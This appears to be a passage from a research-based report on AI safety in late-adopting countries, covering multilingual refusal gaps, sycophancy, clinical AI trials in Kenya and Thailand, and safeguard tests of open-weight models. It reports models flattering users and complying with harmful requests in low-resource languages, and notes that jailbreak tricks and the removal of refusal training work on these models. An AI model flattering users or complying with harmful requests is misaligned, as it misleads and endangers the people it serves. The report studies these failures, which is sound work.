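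Checking by hand is slow but not very expensive. The researchers paid $0.20 per label, so 4,500 labels across six languages cost about $900, or $150 per language. Many health ministries could afford a check of that size before approving a chatbot, if they had someone to organise it.

### Evidence from Asia and Europe

AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how the models performed in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. An acceptable answer had to be both safe and relevant, and where people and the automated grader disagreed, the human label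 counted.

Results in all the languages were within about 10% to 15% of the English result. More than 80% of one model's answers were acceptable, and more than 60% of the other's. Japanese and Mandarin lagged behind English, as Swahili did, so the gap is not confined to languages with little digital text. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. In several languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, which an automated grader could easily misclassify as a refusal.

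*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, February 2025) describes the exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old models. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few people to label the answers. They concluded that literal translation is not enough. For instance, an English name left in a Telugu request mixes two languages and makes the test less realistic.

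Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found a much wider gap in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven with a moderate amount of text and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

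One reason the governments found a smaller gap (10% to 15%) than Aziz and colleagues did (44 points) is that most of the languages the governments tested have far more digital text than Khmer or Sinhala. The choice of model also affects the gap. Gemma 2 9B, the best of the three small models, refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 28.8%. Aziz and colleagues also classified answers only as refusals or non-refusals, so some of the drop in refusals probably came from off-target responses that did no direct harm.

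### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

When a model helps a fraudster in Amharic, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The first problem calls for new training data, while a small adjustment might fix the second.

Researchers can investigate this by looking inside the model. A model turns each request into long lists of numbers, called activations. Suppose researchers average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

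harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They can then give any new request a harmfulness score, which measures how far its activations point in that direction.

Aziz and colleagues worked out the direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. The scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a harmful request picked at random had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages.

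Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones average 2. In Khmer, they average 5 and 1. The scores still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Khmer, but most of the harmful ones score below 6, so the model answers them.

To test whether the low scores were the cause, Aziz and colleagues raised them artificially. The models then refused many of the requests they had answered before, though they still answered some. Low-resource languages needed a larger increase. This is stronger evidence than a correlation.

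If the researchers are right, repairs could require little data and no retraining. Their correction needs only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the local language. They judged it by the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. In the low-resource languages, the correction raised this difference from about 34 points (43.9 − 9.8) to 54.5, a large improvement that still leaves these languages well behind English. Only the developer or someone running an open-weight model can apply the correction, because it requires access to the model's internals.

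Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic. They worked out the direction separately for English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in small open-weight models, and then measured how much of the English direction was present in each of the others:

share retained = (English direction · local direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

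The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. A share of 100% would mean that harmful and harmless requests are as far apart in Hausa as in English along the line that matters for refusing in English, while 0% would mean that the Hausa requests are not separated along that line at all.

The share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Hausa retained 1% in Qwen 2.5. In Llama and Mistral, its share was negative, which means that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones. Results were similar whether native speakers had translated the requests literally or rewritten them in local terms.

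Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not reliably carry over to these languages. They call for safety data and tests created with help from local speakers, which would take much more work than collecting 64 examples.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If harmful and harmless requests scored 10 points apart in English and 1 point apart in Twi, Twi would retain only 10% of the English gap. But the model could still tell the two kinds of request apart if individual scores varied by just a fraction of a point. Oppong and colleagues also describe a case that fits the other theory, in which Mistral clearly understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied with a fluent answer.

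The negative shares are harder to reconcile. Oppong and colleagues found one for Amharic in Llama. Aziz and colleagues also tested Amharic and Llama models but found no such reversal. The teams used different requests and examined different layers of the models, and one team used English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

For now, Aziz and colleagues have the better evidence, because they changed the scores and saw refusals change, while Oppong and colleagues only observed. Neither explanation covers the off-target responses, where the model has trouble with the language. Both teams studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and much larger models such as GPT-5.2 may fail for other reasons.

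### Flattery in 38 languages

A model can also do harm by agreeing too readily, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six open-weight models across 38 languages and 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities.

They did not let the models write anything. For each request, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and another that disagreed or refused, and calculated which of the two the model considered more probable, adjusting for length. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the agreeable reply won:

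| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Qwen's rate rose by 19.8 points between the first and last columns on the most dangerous topics and by 18.2 points on neutral ones, so dangerous topics got no extra protection.

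Part of the increase may come from models not understanding the language. A model that could not read Khmer at all would choose between the two replies more or less at random and score about 50%, and several of the rates in the last column are close to that. Random choice can't explain the worst results, though, since several models chose the agreeable reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Even then, a model might choose a reply for its wording rather than its agreeableness, so the test doesn't show how often these models would flatter someone in a real conversation.

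Sarvam-M, which was built for Indian languages, is no more sycophantic in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one. Gemma 3 also has almost no gap between those groups. Shah and colleagues credit training data and better handling of Indian scripts. In languages that it was not built for, Sarvam-M does almost as badly as Mistral. A country adopting AI late can therefore avoid this problem if someone builds a model for its languages. India's market is large enough to attract such work, but Laos's may not be.

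### Different advice in Hindi and Russian

Large commercial models also change their manner from one language to another. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* analyzed 309,815 real conversations in the 20 languages most used on claude.ai. All the conversations involved subjective questions, such as whether to take a new job. An automated tool recorded which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, each answer expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

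They summarised the pattern with four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (admitting uncertainty versus delivering a polished result). Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

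Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore form different impressions of how good it is. If the plan is bad, the Hindi speaker could lose more money. But people in different countries expect different manners, and a warm answer can still contain the necessary warning. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable, but it suspects that uneven training data plays a part.

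The differences are also modest. The four scales account for about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the adjustments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic checked for bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages but could not rule it out. The study provides little evidence about languages outside the top 20, where the other evidence suggests the problems are worst.

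### Fixes that stop at English

Late adopters benefit from earlier failures only if the fixes work in their languages. OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o's flattery did, because the company withdrew the whole update, but narrower fixes may not. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers corrected individual facts inside models. Corrections made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A developer could correct a dangerous error about a drug, confirm the fix in English, and still leave the error in place for Tamil speakers.

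Standard tests can also miss harm that local people would recognise. In experiments covering 11 cultures, Banerjee and colleagues found that models that looked safe on the usual measures of toxic language still gave answers that local reviewers judged insensitive or harmful, such as dismissing local customs or telling only one side of a political dispute. Training the models on local reviewers' preferences reduced such answers considerably.

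Few researchers are looking for these problems. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field's focus on English was growing. Even widely used languages other than English received little attention. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) also reports missing datasets and biased evaluations. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions.

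In one case from their review, Isa Inuwa-Dutse found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as safe for people when used in Hausa. English-speaking users are unlikely to report such a fault, because few would ask about those products.

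## How well do AI systems work in settings where they were not tested?

Suppose a six-week-old baby has a fever but otherwise looks well. Doctors in a well-equipped hospital can test the baby's blood and urine within hours. If the results are reassuring, they can send the baby home without antibiotics and check again the next day. The same plan would be unsafe if a chatbot recommended it to a nurse in a rural clinic with no laboratory, four hours from the nearest hospital. The safe course there is to give a first dose of antibiotics and send the baby to hospital at once.

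Suppose 100 of every 1,000 such babies have a serious bacterial infection. The hospital's tests might catch 95 of them on the first day, and the check the next day might catch most of the others. The nurse can't run the tests, so she follows the part of the advice she can, which is to wait, and all 100 babies go home untreated.

A context gap is a difference in safety between the settings where a system was tested and the setting where it is used. It can arise even when the model handles the user's language perfectly. An answer about dismissal from a job may be based on another country's labour law, and advice on planting maize may be based on a different rainy season. The World Bank compares AI with a tractor built for thousand-acre fields. The mismatch is obvious when the tractor is on a one-acre plot of cassava, but it is harder to notice in a chatbot's advice, which sounds just as confident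 when it doesn't fit local conditions.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, so Google developed a system that looks for the damage in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such a system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test therefore used patients from the population the system was meant to serve, but it included only images clear enough to judge.

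An AI system meant to speed up screening created queues in Thai clinics, where photographs were worse and uploads slower than in the laboratory. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the system at 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses. According to the World Bank, the system rejected more than 20% of the nurses' images because of the lighting. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took over a minute, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours.

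Rejecting a dark photograph is sensible because a guess could miss the disease, but someone still had to decide what to do with the patient. Specialists were far away and hard to reach, so nurses read the written histories of patients whose images had been rejected and discharged those who seemed unlikely to have the disease. A laboratory score leaves out patients whose images are rejected. If a system is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 20%, it gives a correct answer for only 76 of every 100 patients.

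A larger Thai study had better results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and found the system 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. However, regional specialists checked every image as a precaution, and 31.5% of patients were referred onward, some of them only because their images were ungradable.

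Eye screening has since helped in poorer countries too. The World Bank reports that AI screening let clinics in Bangladesh see 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their images than when they had to wait for a person to grade them. A country that starts now can learn from Thailand that it must check its own lighting and internet connections first.

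### Why local data may not be enough

Some systems fail because the patients differ from those in the training data. A group affiliated with Oxford University trained a model on records from British emergency departments to sort suspected COVID-19 patients. Its performance fell sharply on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where patients' ages, backgrounds and illnesses differed.

Training on local data does not always solve the problem, as a cash-transfer programme in Bangladesh shows. During the pandemic, Togo had used mobile-phone records and satellite images to work out who was poorest and sent them money by phone. This missed fewer poor people than choosing the poorest areas. Bangladesh's government and the charity GiveDirectly later tried phone records in a programme for the poorest 21% of households. Researchers visited 5,000 households to measure their consumption and trained a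 model to predict it from their phone use.

The model found only 32% of the poor households, according to the World Bank. An older method, which estimates poverty from a household's possessions, found 52%, and handing out the money at random would have reached 21%. Phone use was a weak guide to poverty in Bangladesh, and 6% of households could not be matched to any phone records. The success in Togo did not indicate that the model would do poorly in Bangladesh, and the researchers discovered this only because they had measured poverty directly and could compare the results.

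### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The most thorough evidence on chatbots in a late-adopting country comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that uses a general-purpose AI model to comment on a patient's notes.

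The first version, which ran on GPT-4o by July 2024, had no Kenyan guidelines in its instructions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits, though follow-up found no patient harmed by it.

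Some of the errors arose because the tool did not fit the local setting. It flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also suggested tests the clinics could not run and drugs they did not stock.

Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care. But the reviewers classed only 3 of the 115 harmful answers as culturally or contextually inappropriate, and they judged 99% of all answers consistent with local guidelines. Wrong drugs and missed diagnoses were far more common, and some of those may also have occurred because the tool suited the setting poorly. Poorly suited advice may do more harm indirectly, because clinicians told other researchers that it made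 them trust the tool less.

Penda then rebuilt the tool, still on GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the changes:

- The instructions now included Kenyan guidelines, information about common local diseases and Penda's own procedures.
- The tool ran automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.
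- Staff adjusted the alerts so that the tool stopped asking for unavailable tests and for details that Penda does not routinely record.
- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds after finding that clinicians were getting advice too late to use it.
- Respected colleagues coached the clinicians, and managers showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved.

To test the new version, Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study's headline count was 39,849 visits, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the other. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

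The study reports relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Together these give the approximate error rates:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
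| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The local work seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the alerts were hidden from clinicians. The share later fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. A ministry that buys the same model without the coaching would probably get results closer to those of the first month.

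There are reasons to discount the results somewhat. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. The physicians also saw only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down, especially for patients' histories, where the gain was largest.

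Patients in the AI group did not report feeling much better than those in the other group. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they were not improving, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

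Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed, one in each group. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

### Trials that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

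Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool's effect could range from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one more.

The trial therefore rules out a large harm to the typical patient, and probably a large benefit too. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

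These results come from private city clinics with digital records, regular audits and on-site laboratories. The tool could help more in a rural public clinic, because there are more errors to prevent. It could also help less, because a correct recommendation to give oxygen is useless if the clinic has no oxygen.

Miller, in *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, reports that an AI assistant brought no significant improvement in care in a World Bank trial at EHA Clinics in Nigeria. Health workers were only slightly more likely to follow the assistant's advice when it matched a physician's decision than when it did not. If people can't tell good advice from bad, a more accurate model will help them less than its test scores suggest.

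All the Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models should make fewer diagnostic mistakes, so a clinic that starts using AI today has an advantage over Penda in 2024. But someone still has to give any model information about which drugs the clinic currently has in stock.

Rich countries can also learn safety lessons from poor ones. Kenya is a late adopter by the share of its people who use AI, but Penda was among the first anywhere to study such an assistant in daily use. It had few earlier adopters to copy, and clinics in Europe can now learn from its mistakes.

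### Seventeen studies out of 9,762

Such trials are rare. Researchers whose work the World Bank describes screened more than 280,000 papers in March 2026 with help from GPT-5, and found 9,762 on AI-based health interventions. They then narrowed these down:

| Studies that also met this condition | Share or number left |
|---|---|
| Supported frontline health workers | 22% |
| Tested the system with real health workers and patients' data | under 4% |
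| Took place in a low-resource setting | 57 studies |
| Measured causal effects on patients' health, or on the quality or efficiency of care | 17 studies |

The World Bank presents 0.2% (17 of 9,762) as the share of all articles on AI in health care that measure effects on patients or care. But its count of 17 would leave out a trial in a London clinic or a trial of software for surgeons, even if it measured those effects. The share across all health AI research must therefore be higher than 0.2%, though this count can't show how much higher.

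Evidence on how well AI works in practice is scarce everywhere, but more so for poorer countries. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a British study, cites a review that found it still unclear whether AI reduces harm from medicines in practice. Fewer than 391 of the 9,762 studies tested a frontline tool in practice. Of those, 57 (at least one in seven) took place in low-resource settings, although low- and middle-income countries have more than four fifths of the world's people. Conditions also vary more across these countries, so a trial in Nairobi may be a poor guide to how a tool would work in a village in Laos.

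### Is flawed AI still safer than the care people get now?

Even a flawed system can be worth using if patients would otherwise get worse care, and existing care is often poor. More than 8 million people die each year of treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries, and poor-quality care accounts for 60% of those deaths, according to J-PAL's *AI for social good*. At Penda, which is better run than most clinics, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI.

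The review of Penda's first version allows a rough comparison. Doctors found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own notes, nearly five times the 7.8% of visits with harmful AI advice. What matters for patients, though, is which advice clinicians acted on. They reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits after using the tool, and they followed harmful advice at least partly in 67:

net gain = 118 − 67 = 51 visits out of 1,469

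Counting minor and serious risks equally, the tool did more good than harm. The margin was fairly small because clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but fixed only 22% of the risks in their own notes. If the tool had given twice as much harmful advice in a less familiar setting, and clinicians had followed the same share, they would have followed harmful advice in 134 visits. The tool would then have done more harm than good, even though harmful advice would still have been far less common than risks in the clinicians' own notes.

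Existing care can also be better than people assume. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had experts rate answers to some of them. All five models scored higher than local clinicians on every measure, though they did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. But Miller reports that in another Rwandan study, of real decisions about whether to refer patients, the health workers were already right 97.9% of the time and no model did better.

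Clinics can also improve care without AI. Before using AI, Penda added simple reminders for common conditions to its electronic records and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. The reminders covered only some conditions, so Penda moved on to AI, but a clinic that has neither might gain more by starting with reminders.

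The case for AI looks strongest where people have no clinician, because they have more to gain from good advice. But they also have nobody to catch bad advice, and the trials in Kenya and Nigeria did not test this situation. In both countries, a trained health worker could overrule the model.

A health ministry can test a tool for clinicians before any patient depends on it. Penda's software has a "shadow mode", which generates comments on real visits without showing them to clinicians. Local doctors could compare the model's advice with what the clinic can provide, much as a bridging study checks an imported medicine in a new population. At 4 cents a patient, running the model on 1,500 visits would cost about $60, plus the doctors' time.

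## Which models do late adopters actually get?

Late adopters benefit from safer models only if they use them, and many do. More than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries, according to the World Bank. But free accounts often come with weaker models than paid ones, and a clinic without a reliable connection may need a model small enough to run on a phone. Some firms download an open-weight model and alter it. Others may suddenly lose access to their supplier's best model if a foreign government orders the supplier to withdraw it.

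### What people can pay for and run

GPT-3.5 scored 16 on Korea's national university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Koreans who didn't pay for ChatGPT were limited to GPT-3.5 when it was the best free model. OpenAI eventually gave free users both newer models, so they got the improvement later.

Organisations that build on a model usually pay by the token. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the price of that model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. If a health ministry's chatbot reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for each question, Opus 5.5 costs:

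(1,000 × $4 + 500 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.014 per question

For ten million questions a year, the ministry would pay $140,000 for Opus 5.5 or $70,000 for Kimi. These figures assume that every language needs the same number of tokens, but models split Amharic into many more tokens than English. If Amharic needed three times as many, the bill for Opus 5.5 would rise to $420,000. So a ministry can face the most pressure to choose a cheap model when it works in a language that cheap models handle badly.

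Poor internet connections narrow the choice of models further. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), and 68% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no consistent internet access in 2024. An app for those schools has to run on a phone or laptop, and the best open-weight models are far too big for that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would need the memory of almost 190 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

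Small models improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Most phones are less powerful than such a card, so their users wait longer for models this capable to run on them.

Local developers can also build new products on old models. Nearly 200 people from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. They built it on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Their extra training taught it about the region, but the underlying model was already behind the newest ones.

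### What a cheaper model loses in Yoruba

Anthropic sells models at several prices, with Haiku the cheapest. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* shows how well each current model does on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages. The table gives the share of its English score that each model keeps in five other languages:

| Model | Yoruba | Swahili | Bengali | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
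| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.6% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.0% | 94.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 98.1% |

The cheapest model scores almost as well in Spanish as in English. In Yoruba, it scores 13% lower than in English, while Fable 5.2 scores only 1.5% lower.

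The real difference is probably larger, because cheaper models usually also score lower in English. Suppose, with invented scores, that Fable answers 92 of 100 questions correctly in English and Haiku answers 85. In Yoruba, Fable would get about 91 right and Haiku 74. Fable's wrong answers would rise from 8 to 9, and Haiku's from 15 to 26.

These scores measure ability, not safety. A model could answer every exam question correctly in Yoruba and still help a fraudster write a scam. But a model that gives wrong facts about a drug can hurt the person who asked, and one that misreads a request may not recognise that it is dangerous. Among the older models, Haiku 4.5 gave off-target responses in African languages about twice as often as Opus 4.8.

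Everyday performance in Yoruba may be worse than these scores, because Anthropic let each model think for as long as it could, which costs more than a typical chatbot answer, and because exam questions are tidier than messages typed on a phone. The figures still support the case for starting late. On a similar test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, once a leading model, kept only about 71% of its English score in Japanese, the language of a rich country. The cheapest current Claude model loses a smaller share in Yoruba.

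### DeepSeek's share of the market

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in 2025. In Africa, people used it two to four times as much as in other regions. It had little uptake in North America, Europe, Israel or South Korea.

DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card. Huawei and other partners promoted it in Africa and built it into telecom services. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that the chatbot tended to do well where it was the default on widely sold Chinese phones. American companies restrict their services in Cuba and Russia, so many people there have fewer choices.

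Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its employees from using it, so it has a commercial interest in how governments see this trend. If the DeepSeek figures come mainly from Windows computers, as Microsoft's other estimates do, they may also miss much of the use on Huawei phones, and the true shares could be higher. But four times a small share is still modest, and most Africans who use AI may well be using an American chatbot.

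### How safeguards compare in Chinese and American models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company that was probably the most capable of its kind when it came out in June. The results were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI added a publicly known trick for getting around safeguards.
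- It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw, where nobody announced a bad purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.
- None of the publicly available attacks managed to hijack it when it worked as an agent. An automated attacker had a harder time against it than against other open-weight models, but an easier time than against American closed ones.

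GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, where it refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The choice of tasks probably explains the difference, since GLM-5.2 also complied with every request in CAISI's attack-building tests.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates". But a British institute, UK AISI, has since reached a similar view of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

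The more serious problem is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers include in the public versions. This comparison is relevant to a firm in Lagos deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which could have its own filters.

These tests are also little help in judging whether a farmer in Uganda gets safe advice on pesticides, because they mostly cover harm that a skilled user could do to others. In African languages, DeepSeek 3.2 gave harmful responses about twice as often as GPT-5.2 but far less often than Haiku 4.5. A ministry that ruled out Chinese models and bought the cheapest American one could have ended up with a less safe chatbot.

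But it would have had more to read before deciding. Z.ai published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2. In an opinion piece for Just Security, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department writes that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. That goes too far if it means they do no testing, since outsiders can't see private tests, but a late adopter can only learn from published ones. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has existed since 2023.

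### What open weights change

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from everyone within days because the model ran on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way once others have downloaded it. OpenAI can publish a corrected version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that recommended toxic local products when people used it in Hausa, but every firm that downloaded the old version has to hear about the fault, test the replacement and install it.

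AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other protections that are lost when people download a model's weights. The developer can't monitor use, ban abusive customers or add filters that everyone must use. People who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. The correction that made small models refuse more harmful requests in Khmer and Yoruba relied on access to their internals, and the same access lets someone make a model refuse less.

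That access also lets local groups do things they can't do with a hosted model. A university in Ibadan could measure how well its copy handles Yoruba, retrain it on local examples and publish the result for others to use. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patients' data never leave the building. A ministry that has checked a downloaded model on 1,500 clinic visits can keep using that same model next year, whereas a hosted model's developer may replace it, making the ministry's check out of date.

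Whether open weights make a country safer depends on who runs them. A well-staffed hospital can add its own filters and keep up with corrections. A small company that downloads a model to save money probably won't, and its customers may not know which model they are using.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from about three to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. A downloaded copy falls further behind as closed models improve.

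Other groups estimate longer gaps. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on questions CAISI keeps private and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
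| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
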